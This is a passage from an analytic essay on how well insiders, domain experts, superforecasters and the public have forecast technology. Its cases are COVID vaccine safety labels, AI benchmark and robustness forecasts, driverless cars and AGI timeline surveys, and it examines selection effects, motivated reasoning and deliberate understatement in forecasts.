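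The first widely used vaccine was Comirnaty, made by Pfizer and BioNTech. Its label, as revised by the FDA in February 2026, has no boxed warning (FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information*). It has an ordinary warning about myocarditis and pericarditis, inflammation of the heart muscle and of the lining around the heart. The labels of this vaccine and Moderna's have included that information since 2021, and the FDA has since made both companies add estimates of how often the conditions occur (FDA, 2025). The Medical Letter's *2026-2027 COVID-19 Vaccination* (October 2026), a review of the latest vaccines, described myocarditis as a rare side effect and mentioned no boxed warning.

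The experts have therefore been closer so far. If we score the boxed-warning question as "no", the experts' median gets a Brier score of 0.09 and the public's gets 0.35. For the trial that might have failed, the scores are 0.16 and 0.30. But these are only two questions about the same vaccine effort, and a group that was simply more optimistic would have scored better on both.

The boxed-warning question also had no end date, so "no" can never be final. The answer came close to changing in December 2025. Bloomberg's *FDA Plans to Put Black Box Warning on Covid-19 Vaccines* (2025) relayed a CNN report that the FDA was preparing a boxed warning, led by its top vaccine regulator. Three days later, the head of the FDA said the agency had "no plans" for one, although some officials had recommended it, according to Bloomberg's *FDA Chief Says No Plans to Put Boxed Warning on Covid Vaccines* (2025).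 To get this question right, a forecaster had to predict both the vaccine's risks and the views of officials who would be in office five years later.

Even the experts' 30% looks high by historical standards. More than 400 medicines have boxed warnings, but an infectious disease doctor told Scientific American that vaccines with such warnings are "exceedingly rare". The experts may have had good reasons to expect more trouble from a new kind of vaccine developed in a hurry, but the public would need even better reasons to justify its 59%.

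Experts also did better than the public at forecasting COVID-19, another health hazard, though not a new technology. In April 2020, Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter (2021), in *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19*, asked 140 British experts and 2,086 members of the public to forecast the pandemic to the end of the year. The typical expert predicted 30,000 British deaths and the typical member of the public 20,000. The official count was 75,346. Participants also gave a range that they thought had a 75% chance of containing the answer. The range contained it for only 36% of the experts and 10% of the public, so even the experts were far too confident.

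Specialist knowledge may help less with a rare side effect such as myocarditis, because a trial can easily produce no cases of it. The label estimates about 8 cases of myocarditis or pericarditis per million doses in people under 65, in the week after a dose of the 2023–24 vaccine. The rate is about 27 per million in males aged 12 to 24. Comirnaty's main trial gave the original vaccine to 22,026 people, normally in two doses, or about 44,000 doses in total. If the overall rate had been 8 per million, the trial would have produced about a third of a case on average, with a 70% chance of producing none.

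Finding no cases of heart inflammation in the trial would not have ruled out a much higher rate. 44,000 doses without a case would give 95% confidence only that the rate was below about 68 per million, by the same reasoning that gives 275 million miles for driverless cars. The trial was large enough to show that the vaccine worked, but the evidence of heart inflammation came from monitoring after the vaccines were in general use. In July 2020, the people running the trial had no way to observe a risk that small, and their inside knowledge would have done little to help them forecast it.

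## Machine learning: forecasts of capability and of robustness

Since 2021 several groups have predicted how well AI systems would score on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions that researchers use to compare systems. Most of the groups underestimated progress, as the vaccine experts did in 2020, and generalists were usually further off than specialists. The best-known forecast of progress on safety, however, was too optimistic. It concerned robustness, a model's ability to keep giving correct answers when someone has altered its inputs to fool it.

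### The tournament of 2022

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, generalists and specialists answered the same questions. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, who made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The organisers rewarded both accuracy and persuasive arguments. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers.

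AI did better than either group expected on four of those questions. The table gives the probabilities each group assigned to the actual outcomes, taken from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| What happened | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, multiple-choice exams in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
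| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If we treat these as four yes-or-no questions, the experts' Brier score is 0.58 and the superforecasters' is 0.82, both much worse than always saying 50%. But all four results went the same way, so the scores measure only how hopeful each group was, as with the cancer experiments in mice. The results also share a cause, the rapid improvement of large language models (systems trained on huge amounts of text), so they are closer to one surprise than to four.

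Both groups expected too much progress on the tournament's climate questions. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the typical superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the typical domain expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. Their better AI forecasts may therefore owe something to enthusiasm for their own subject as well as to knowledge of it.

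Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and domain experts were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that chance could explain. A sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

Individual forecasters of both kinds failed to beat two rules that require no expertise, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Those rules suited many of the questions, which concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Combining forecasts improved accuracy more than choosing between forecasters. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, which made it slightly better than predicting no change but no better than extending the trend.

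The tournament is better evidence about domain experts than about insiders. *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* explains that the full group of experts also included people who study existential risk in general and specialists answering questions outside their field. The table covers only domain experts, but the institute grouped people by expertise, not by employer, so we can't tell from these figures whether staff at AI companies did better than academics.

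The AI results also did not settle the argument the tournament was about. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that the specialists were more pessimistic than the superforecasters about threats to humanity, especially from AI, and that four months of discussion barely changed either group's views. The specialists' greater accuracy on the benchmarks is little reason to trust their long-range fears, because the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their beliefs about long-run risks.

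### Four benchmarks, one of them about safety

A smaller contest had already tested forecasts of capability and robustness together. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley whose group had created the MATH benchmark, commissioned forecasts of the best score any AI system would have on each of four benchmarks at the end of June in each of the next four years. Between 60 and 70 people took part through Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. The first results came in June 2022.

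| Benchmark | Crowd's forecast | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in videos) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, robust accuracy (labelling altered photographs) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The scores on MATH and MMLU both fell outside the range that the crowd had thought 90% likely. Low pay may have contributed, since the average prize was about $20 per question, and so may the website's limit on how much uncertainty people could express. But Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, to forecast the MATH score in 2026. The group gave only about a one-in-four chance that it would be above 50.3%, a score that AI reached in 2022.

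Google published Minerva, a model that scored 50.3% on MATH, on 30 June 2022, just as the forecasts fell due. The previous record was about 7%, so if Google had published a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high instead of far too low.

The crowd's forecasts for later years were too low whatever day Google had chosen. In 2021 it expected MATH scores of 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. Steinhardt (2023) reports in *AI forecasting two years in* that the record had already reached 69.6% by June 2023. That was higher than all three forecasts, and AI passed the 2025 figure two to three years early.

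### Formal forecasts and hallway remarks

After the first year, Steinhardt suspected the typical machine learning researcher would have done even worse than the crowd. He had found the crowd's forecasts for MATH surprisingly high, and he thought most researchers expected less progress than he did. Somebody had told his group that MATH was pointless because it was so far beyond what AI could do. But researchers had not registered any forecasts that could test his suspicion.

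A year later he ranked five sets of forecasts for MATH and MMLU. He put himself and the crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, roughly tied for first. The tournament's AI experts came next, then its superforecasters, and finally the latest Hypermind forecasts. The specialists had beaten the generalists, the opposite of what he had expected.

He couldn't grade the tournament's forecasts directly, because they were about 2024 and he was writing in 2023. Instead he took the score that each group had given only a 5% chance of being exceeded in 2024, and used Metaculus's newer forecasts to re-estimate that chance. For the superforecasters it was about 25% on MATH and 50% on MMLU. For the experts it was 15% and 30%, so they had also been overconfident, but less so.

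Steinhardt thought the change was partly due to experts putting more effort into their forecasts. The opinions he had in mind in 2022 came from hallway conversations, whereas the tournament's experts gave numerical forecasts and had a small financial incentive to get them right. He also acknowledged a possible selection effect, since experts who bother to register forecasts may be better informed than those who don't. He concluded that experts' formal predictions deserve more trust than their informal remarks.

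That advice is sensible, but his comparison can't prove it, because the two sets of opinions came from different people at different times. The hallway remarks date from when the best MATH score was 7%. The tournament stayed open until October 2022, four months after Minerva's release, and one participant cited the crowd's earlier error as "a warning to not underestimate future progress". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* says machine learning researchers had improved their calibration by the contest's second year, but nobody had measured it in the first.

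The experts' lead may have come partly from hearing the news sooner. In the tournament's first stage, the superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would be above 55%. They had not anticipated Minerva, which appeared close to that stage's deadline, and Steinhardt notes that the experts may have known about it in time.

People inside a company can learn a result long before the public does. A forecaster who entered both contests wrote in a comment on Steinhardt's article that they had skipped the MMLU question because they knew OpenAI's GPT-4 result many months before the public. Another reader wanted people with private information to take part, since that would make the forecasts more accurate. A third replied that anyone who learns a secret in confidence has a duty not to trade on it. If well-informed insiders usually stay out for that reason, forecasting contests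 will understate how much insiders know about the near future.

Steinhardt's own forecasts show another way specialist knowledge can help. In July 2022 he listed ways MATH scores might rise over the following year, including further training on mathematics, better methods of getting a model to reason step by step, and larger models. He found it easy to imagine a total gain of 14 points, and the actual gain was almost 20. He had identified most of the causes, though he forgot that newer models would also learn from more data. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th, both well within the range he expected. He may have been lucky, since there were only two questions.

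### Surveys since 2023

Later forecasters have come closer on benchmarks. At the end of 2024 the website AI Digest began a survey in which 421 people forecast the state of AI a year later. About three-quarters said they had professional or academic experience in AI, mostly five years or less, and half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, so they were not typical of either insiders or outsiders. Epoch AI, a research group, compared their median forecasts with the results.

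| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks; 1 is the human baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

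Two forecasts were almost exactly right, two were too low and one was too high. Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 gave higher forecasts than the rest, but they were no more accurate.

Respondents were less accurate about risks. OpenAI's framework rated its models' risks as low, medium, high or critical, and respondents estimated the chance that each rating would rise during 2025. The median estimates were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. The three forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, about the same as forecasting 50% each time.

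The weapons rating went from medium to high. A model could reach "high" by giving someone with basic training, such as an introductory biology course, enough help to create such a threat. Epoch AI thinks respondents mainly underestimated how much AI could help non-experts. Some also expected OpenAI to avoid reporting a higher risk. OpenAI rates its own models and can change the categories, so these questions are less reliable than a public benchmark. Nobody could score a fourth forecast, on persuasion, because OpenAI dropped that category from its framework in April 2025.

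The survey respondents also underestimated AI companies' revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to be earning a combined $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, about half the actual figure of $30.4 billion. But they overestimated public concern. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did.

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel should eventually provide a better comparison, because every month it asks AI experts, superforecasters and the public the same questions. One question is about how long a software task a model can complete 80% of the time, as measured by the evaluation group METR. A task's length is the time it takes a human expert. The record was 1.5 hours when the April 2026 survey opened. The median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours among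 experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that on 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR put a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. That passed the public's forecast and nearly reached those of the other two groups, more than seven months before the question closes at the end of December. All three groups have probably once again forecast too little progress.

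In 2022 the superforecasters expected slower AI progress than the experts did, but they now expect AI to manage eight-hour tasks by 2028, while the experts say 2030 and the public 2037. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, they also changed their forecasts of how much AI will affect society by 2040 more than the experts did. An adviser who learned from the 2022 tournament that generalists expect too little from AI might add a few points to their forecasts, but that correction may no longer be needed.

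AI researchers as a whole have also moved their dates earlier. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. Taken together, they gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. A similar survey in 2022 had put that date at 2060. Fusion researchers' dates, by contrast, had moved later. Neither AI survey's date can be scored yet, but a 13-year shift in one year suggests that researchers had not foreseen the progress of 2023.

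Forecasters haven't always underestimated AI progress. Open Philanthropy cites a July 2021 analysis of 64 AI questions on Metaculus, which found weak, inconclusive signs that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred. The evidence of underestimation comes mostly from later years, when language models improved unusually quickly, so the pattern may not continue if progress slows.

### Has progress on robustness been slower than expected?

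None of the later surveys included a forecast of how quickly researchers would make AI safer. OpenAI's risk ratings measure how dangerous a model's abilities are, which is closer to capability. The only forecast left is the Hypermind crowd's, which was a score of 70.4% on altered photographs.

CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of thing, such as cats and lorries. To measure robustness, a program searches for tiny changes to each photograph that will make the model mislabel it. In the standard version of this test, each of a pixel's three colour values, which run from 0 to 255, can change by at most 8. The robust accuracy is the share of photographs that the model still labels correctly after this search. A better search might find mistakes that this one missed, so a published score is an upper limit on the model's true robust accuracy.

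The record in June 2022 was 66.6%, 3.8 points below the forecast. Unlike the scores on MATH and MMLU, it fell within the range that the crowd considered plausible. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports a model that raised the record by about three points to 73.71%, so an earlier model must already have passed 70.4%. The forecast was therefore less than two years too early. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranks the 2024 model first on RobustBench, the field's main leaderboard, so progress seems to have stalled since then.

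Part of the remaining gap may be impossible to close. In the study that set the 2024 record, people also couldn't label many of the altered photographs that the model had got wrong. The changes had sometimes ruined the picture, so even perfect human judgement would not score 100%. If the record levels off near that limit, the reason could be that the test has few valid questions left for models to solve.

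A high score wouldn't make a system safe from someone determined to break it. A driverless car meets rare situations by chance, but an attacker looks for the failures and can use one again and again. If a model labels 73.71% of altered photographs correctly, an attacker who tries ten at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one that it gets wrong:

1 − 0.7371¹⁰ ≈ 0.95

Even if the model got 99% right, an attacker with 300 photographs would have the same 95% chance of finding one it got wrong. The forecast included a date and a level of accuracy, but reaching that level would not have shown that any real hazard was small.

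A different benchmark might have reversed the result. ImageNet has larger photographs than CIFAR-10, in 1,000 categories. In 2023 the safety research nonprofit FAR.AI reported 43% robust accuracy for a leading method on ImageNet, with changes of up to 4 in each colour value. *VanillaBench* (2026), a review of how much ordinary accuracy models lose when they are made robust, lists a model at 62%. The two tests may have differed in other ways, but that is a much bigger gain than on CIFAR-10 over a similar period. Progress on CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, has been much slower. *VanillaBench* also found that robust CIFAR-10 models were about 5 to 8 points less accurate on unaltered photographs than ordinary models of the same design. Companies that care most about ordinary accuracy may therefore decline to use the robust models, and a record robustness score would not show this.

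In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), FAR.AI researchers also made a forecast about robustness in general. They gave a 20% chance that the problem would be solved before "transformative AI" arrives, a 45% chance that it would be solved afterwards, and a 35% chance that it would never be solved. They counted it as solved if nobody could, in practice, exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe. The forecast gives no dates, and "never" could be disproved but not confirmed. They also wrote that, for people who expect transformative AI soon, a solution within the next decade seems unlikely. A scorer could check that in 2033, but would first have to decide what evidence would show that nobody can exploit AI systems in this way.

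These researchers are insiders because they work on robustness professionally, but their incentives differ from those of a chief executive who sells cars. A safety nonprofit has more reason to present its problem as hard and urgent than to promise an early solution. But evidence also supported their pessimism. Researchers first described the weakness in image classifiers in 2013, and ten years of defences had brought only modest gains.

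They also argued against a more hopeful prediction, common among safety researchers, that AI would naturally become robust as it became more capable. To test it, they attacked KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any human. Their attacking program won 97% of its games after using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. This shows that superhuman skill at one game doesn't guarantee robustness, though FAR.AI accepts that more general systems might be more robust. The prediction had no date, so it can't count as a missed forecast.

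The evidence that people have expected too much progress on safety is therefore very weak. It rests on one crowd's forecast for one benchmark, which missed by 3.8 points, within the crowd's own margin of error. The evidence that people expected too little progress in capability is much stronger because it comes from several groups and many benchmarks, even if the same advances in language models caused most of the surprises.

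Strong evidence about capability is still useful for forecasting safety, because many safety forecasts are about which of two events will come first. FAR.AI's 20% depends on both when transformative AI arrives and when somebody solves robustness. Suppose a company expects to make its systems robust in 2033, three years before it expects them to become dangerous. In Steinhardt's contest, AI reached the MATH score in the crowd's last forecast two to three years early, and robustness arrived as much as two years late. With errors of that size, the company could make its systems robust anywhere from a year before they become dangerous to two years after.

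## Why insiders' public forecasts may lean early

The dates companies have publicly predicted for driverless cars and fusion plants have mostly been too early, although specialists in wind power and vaccines expected progress to be slower than it was. Any of four causes could produce an early forecast, and each would leave different evidence.

| Cause | Does the speaker believe the date? | Evidence that would reveal it |
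|---|---|---|
| Who enters the field | Yes | People who joined already expected earlier dates than people who stayed out |
| Who gets heard | Yes | A survey of the whole field gives later dates than its public statements |
| Motivated reasoning | Yes | People's dates move earlier once they have a stake, without new evidence |
| Deliberate understatement | No | The same person gives a later date when an early one brings no advantage |

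The planning fallacy can also make dates early, but it needs neither a stake nor an audience.

### Who enters the field

People who expect a technology to arrive soon are more likely to make a career of it. Suppose that everyone who might join a field has a view on how long its main problem will take to solve. The views follow a bell curve with an average of 20 years, which happens to be correct, and a standard deviation of 10. If only the more optimistic half joins, the insiders' average is:

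20 − 10 × √(2/π) ≈ 12 years

The people who stay out forecast 28 years on average. Each group is eight years off, even though nobody has reasoned badly. Insiders are further off in a smaller field. If only the most optimistic quarter joins, their forecasts average about 7 years and everyone else's about 24. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* applies the same reasoning to AI, where the people who join are a small minority and so probably have most of the bias.

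Some evidence suggests that enthusiasts join the industry. Tennant, Stares and colleagues (2022), in *Driverless Futures?*, surveyed 80 people with a professional interest in self-driving cars, about three-quarters of whom had a role in developing them. On average, they were about as enthusiastic about technology as the most enthusiastic tenth of men in surveys of the British and American public. But the sample was small, the researchers recruited people they knew or found through specialist forums, and working on the cars may have made them enthusiastic. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to ask students for their forecasts and then see who joins the industry.

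The same survey suggests another reason for early dates. The experts tended to accept a lower safety standard than the public, who most often wanted the cars to be safer than the safest human driver. So an engineer could expect the same progress as a passenger and still give an earlier year for "safe enough".

### A misread column in a spreadsheet

For a few years it seemed that working in AI made no difference to people's forecasts about it. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, compared 62 "expert" and 33 "non-expert" predictions of when AI would match human abilities and found almost the same pattern in both. The predicted date was 16 to 25 years away in 34% of the expert predictions and 39% of the non-expert ones. They saw no sign that expertise improved the predictions.

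But their published spreadsheet had no column dividing experts from non-experts. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, concluded that Armstrong and Sotala had probably misread a column recording how each person arrived at a date. One entry in that column was "expert authority", which seems to have meant that the person relied on an expert's intuition, their own or someone else's, without further argument. Exactly 62 predictions had that label. An AI researcher who gave reasons therefore counted as a non-expert, and five people, including Rodney Brooks, were in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made a mistake.

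AI Impacts then separated forecasters who work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human abilities, from those who research narrower kinds of AI. The medians below come from AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions*, and the percentages from Armstrong's own regrouping, which also includes older statements.

| Group | Statements since 2000 | Median date since 2000 | Expected a wait of 10–25 years | Expected a wait of over 75 years |
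|---|---|---|---|---|
| Futurists | 6 | 2031 | 47% | 20% |
| AGI researchers | 13 | 2033 | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 6 | 2101 | 13% | 50% |

AGI researchers and futurists gave the earliest dates, and people outside the field gave by far the latest. The groups are tiny, and one person quickly sorted the forecasters into them, partly from his own knowledge of who they were.

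The gap could come from knowledge as well as bias. AGI researchers may see progress before other AI researchers hear of it, and the public may hear of it last. Either this head start or selection would put the three groups in this order. In *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?*, Grace (2015) looked for differences in how each group's dates were spread out. The planning fallacy might shorten every wait by the same proportion. Selection would make the AGI researchers look like the optimistic end of the wider field. Knowledge might produce a narrow band of agreement, or a gap at dates that well-informed people know to avoid. All three explanations roughly fitted the data, but Grace found it hard to believe that selection played no part.

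Later surveys give the knowledge explanation some support. If AGI researchers knew something that other researchers didn't, the others should have moved towards their dates as that knowledge spread. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015), which the group has kept updating, includes three surveys of authors at leading machine learning conferences between 2015 and 2022, with medians from 2059 to 2061. The median in the 2023 survey was 2047. But merely hopeful people would look equally wise after a few years of unexpectedly fast progress, as with the "leading experts" on wind power.

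### Who gets heard

Suppose a conference organiser asks ten people from the original population, whose views average 20 years, and invites the one with the earliest date to speak. If the ten formed their views independently, the earliest date will on average be 1.54 standard deviations below the mean:

20 − 10 × 1.54 ≈ 5 years

If all ten come from the optimistic half that joined the field, the speaker's forecast averages about one year. Real speakers are probably less extreme, because people in one field read the same papers and organisers don't choose speakers only for their forecasts. But selecting who joins and then who speaks can turn a correct average of 20 years into a very early public forecast, even if everyone is sincere.

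AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives several reasons why early dates get more attention. Someone who expects human-level AI in ten years has more reason to write a book about it than someone who expects it in a hundred, and a publisher has more reason to print it. People who compile predictions can also leave out later dates. For example, the futurist Ray Kurzweil bet Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test (pass for a human in conversation) by 2029. The collection that Armstrong and Sotala used included Kurzweil's "yes" as a prediction but not Kapor's "no".

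Surveys avoid some of these problems because most people agree to take part before they see the questions. In a rough comparison, AI Impacts found that surveys put human-level AI about a decade later than public statements by similar people did. The comparison didn't control for most other differences, so the size of the gap is very uncertain.

A conference survey also reaches people in the audience, though they have all chosen to attend. In March 2009, 21 people at AGI-09, a conference on AGI, answered questions about future milestones. Their median date for an even chance of AI passing the Turing test was 2040, according to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*. Three years earlier, 41% of researchers surveyed at a meeting for AI's fiftieth anniversary said simulating every aspect of human intelligence would take more than 50 years, and another 41% said it would never happen. Some of the difference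 is because that milestone is harder.

Müller and Bostrom (2016) made a fairer comparison in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* by asking four groups the same questions in 2012 and 2013. The table gives each group's median date for a 50% chance of machines that can do most jobs as well as a typical person, and its average probability that the long-term result would be "extremely bad", meaning an existential catastrophe.

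| Group | Replied | Median date | Chance of an "extremely bad" result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attendees of two AGI conferences | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 24% |
| Attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 18% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 2050 | 6% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 8% |

The AGI attendees' date was eight to ten years earlier than the others'. The true gap between them and the wider field could be larger, because only 10% of the Greek researchers replied, and those who thought the question silly may have ignored it.

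Outsiders sometimes give earlier dates than insiders. AI Impacts' list includes a 2017 survey by Toby Walsh in which the median date was 2061 among AI experts and 2039 among non-experts. The six outsiders in the older collection had all made public statements, whereas Walsh's 548 non-experts had only answered a survey. An outsider with an unremarkable opinion has little reason to publish it, so the outsiders we hear from may be unusually sceptical. Comparing the most outspoken insiders and outsiders would then exaggerate how much the two groups disagree.

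For driverless cars, the date Musk gave publicly in 2015 was 2017, thirteen years earlier than the median answer from three groups of people in the field. *When will most cars be able to drive fully automatically?* (Bazilinskyy, Kyriakidis and colleagues, 2019) reports that 217 people at the Automated Vehicles Symposium in San Francisco said in July 2014 when they expected fully automated cars to reach the American market, and their median answer was 2030. Steven Underwood, who ran the survey, got the same median from a panel of 20 experts and from attendees at a car engineers' conference, according to his slides for *Future of Automated Vehicles* (2015).

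University of Michigan-Dearborn's *The road ahead* (2014) reports that most of its panel expected automated city driving to reach the market by 2025. That forecast was about right, given Waymo's taxi services. Most of the panel also expected automated freeway driving by 2020, which was too early. Even so, the industry's famous names publicly gave much earlier dates than survey respondents did.

Surveys outside these conferences gave mixed results. Bazilinskyy and colleagues asked 18,970 members of the public when most cars in their country would be able to drive themselves, and the median answer was also 2030. That is more optimistic than the attendees' answer, because a new kind of car takes years after it goes on sale to make up most of the cars in a country. People at a technical university gave a median of 2040. In a 2014 survey of 3,500 London transport professionals, about half expected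 cars that drive themselves in limited settings to be commonplace by 2050, and 30% said they never would be. Hardly any of Underwood's respondents had said "never", though he had asked when the cars would first go on sale.

Members of the public who had heard of Google's car or Tesla's Autopilot tended to give earlier dates. Publicity may have been one reason. If so, the public's optimism came partly from insiders, and the public's agreement with an early date would add little evidence for it.

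### Motivated reasoning and deliberate understatement

A stake can also change what people believe after they join. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), the psychologist Ziva Kunda proposed how this might happen. People who mainly want to be accurate use the methods they think are best, while people who want a particular conclusion search their memories for facts and rules that support it, and may combine these into new arguments. They keep an "illusion of objectivity" because they don't notice that they would have recalled different facts if they had wanted a different conclusion. An engineer who hopes for an early launch might remember the five problems the team solved last year and forget the two that came back.

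Kunda also argued that people can believe what they want only if they have a justification that would persuade a neutral observer. If so, motivated reasoning should affect beliefs most where the evidence is thin. Evidence about rare accidents is thin, for example, because a clean record over a few million miles is consistent with very different death rates.

It is hard to show that a wish caused a belief. Critics in the 1970s pointed out that people might reach flattering conclusions simply because their past experience made those conclusions plausible. An engineer whose last three projects succeeded has a legitimate reason to expect the next one to succeed. Neither the wind survey nor Benjamin and colleagues' earlier study of trial investigators found a clear effect of having a stake.

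Kunda's review suggests a partial remedy. In several experiments, people showed less bias when they expected to have to justify their judgements to others. In some of these, this worked only if people were told before they saw the evidence. Asking chief executives to defend a date they have already announced may therefore come too late to reduce bias.

Some insiders may not believe the dates they give. Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish researcher who studies large construction projects, argues that promoters often understate costs and delays on purpose. Projects compete for the same money, so a promoter who gives honest figures loses to one whose project looks better on paper. By the time the true cost is clear, stopping would waste what has already been spent. Flyvbjerg points out that cost forecasts did not improve over many decades, although honest forecasters should have learned from their mistakes.

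That argument is suggestive, but honest people can also fail to learn, as Buehler's students did when they remembered their past delays and still forecast too early. Competition can also produce early dates from unbiased forecasters. Suppose five honest teams bid for a project that would take any of them ten years. Their estimates are right on average, with a standard deviation of two years, and the funder picks the shortest. The winning estimate will average about 7.7 years. To show deliberate understatement, an investigator needs evidence that the promoter privately expected the project to take longer.

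Stock analysts publish both recommendations to buy or sell a company's shares and forecasts of its earnings. Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2009), in *Do Security Analysts Speak In Two Tongues?*, used both to separate sincere optimism from deliberate distortion. An analyst who sincerely overrates a company should be too positive in both. An analyst who wants to please the company's managers has a reason to recommend the shares warmly but forecast low earnings, because managers like to announce results that beat the forecast. Small investors tend to take recommendations at face value, while large ones discount them.

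The researchers studied about 2,500 companies from 1994 to 2002. Analysts whose banks had helped a company sell its shares gave it more positive recommendations than other analysts did, but more negative earnings forecasts. Among these analysts, those who gave the most positive recommendations made the lowest forecasts, which sincere optimism can't explain. If they had made the highest forecasts instead, that wouldn't have proved they were sincere, because an analyst can exaggerate a view that is already favourable. Individual analysts also tended to keep pairing positive recommendations with low forecasts, so a record of telling different audiences different things is a useful warning.

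We could test technology companies in the same way by comparing the date in a press release with the date in a contract that penalises lateness. Tesla's lawyers called full self-driving an "aspirational goal" after Musk had forecast it, but they were defending a lawsuit, so this is weak evidence of what he believed in 2015. Managers may also be sincere but badly informed if they are in MacKenzie's certainty trough.

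In other cases insiders seem to have believed their own forecasts. Trial investigators were far too confident of finishing on time even in a survey where they had little to gain, so most were apparently deceiving themselves. At AGI-09, most participants doubted that another $100 billion a year would bring human-level AI much sooner. Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel (2010), in *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, took this as a sign of sincerity, because these researchers would have gained most from the money. The fusion committees, by contrast, tied their dates to the budgets they wanted, though the reactors did need the money.

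### Outsiders' motives

People without a stake in a technology's success can still have reasons to favor a particular date. A critic who has called driverless cars hype for ten years will look foolish if they arrive next year. A company selling a rival technology may benefit if investors think the alternative is decades away, and a journalist can get a good story from a breakthrough or a fiasco. General opinions can also lean late without such a motive. Steinhardt suspected this of the hallway remarks he had heard from machine learning researchers.

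Safety campaigners have reason to prefer an early date for dangerous AI, which makes their work urgent, and a late date for solving its safety problems, which makes the work look neglected. AI companies raising money may also want investors to expect powerful AI soon, but they have reason to promise that safety will be ready in time. A campaigner and a chief executive could therefore agree about when powerful AI will arrive but disagree about when it will be safe.

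Müller and Bostrom's results are consistent with this, since the AGI attendees gave both the earliest date and the highest chance of catastrophe. Wishful thinking alone doesn't easily explain both. Worry may have drawn some of them to the subject, and one of the conferences was about AI's impacts and risks. Or they may have had good reasons for both estimates.

Removing the most obvious conflict of interest doesn't guarantee honesty either. Malmendier and Shanthikumar also studied analysts whose banks had not helped the company sell its shares, and as a group these analysts did not show the pattern of warm recommendations and low forecasts. But when they measured each analyst separately, between 44% and 76% showed strong signs of deliberate distortion, depending on the measure. These analysts still had reasons to please managers, who sometimes stopped talking to analysts who gave poor ratings.

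## Choosing the cases to compare with

Almost everyone who forecasts a technology has some reason to prefer one date to another. One way to avoid this bias is to set their opinions aside and look up how long similar problems took to solve. But someone still has to decide which problems are similar, and that choice can change the answer more than any forecaster's bias.

### The inside view and the outside view

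Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) argue in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* that people tend to treat the problem in front of them as unique and to take an inside view of it. This means forecasting from the plan and from imagined scenarios while neglecting statistics from past cases. The outside view starts from those statistics. Insiders and outsiders can each take either view.

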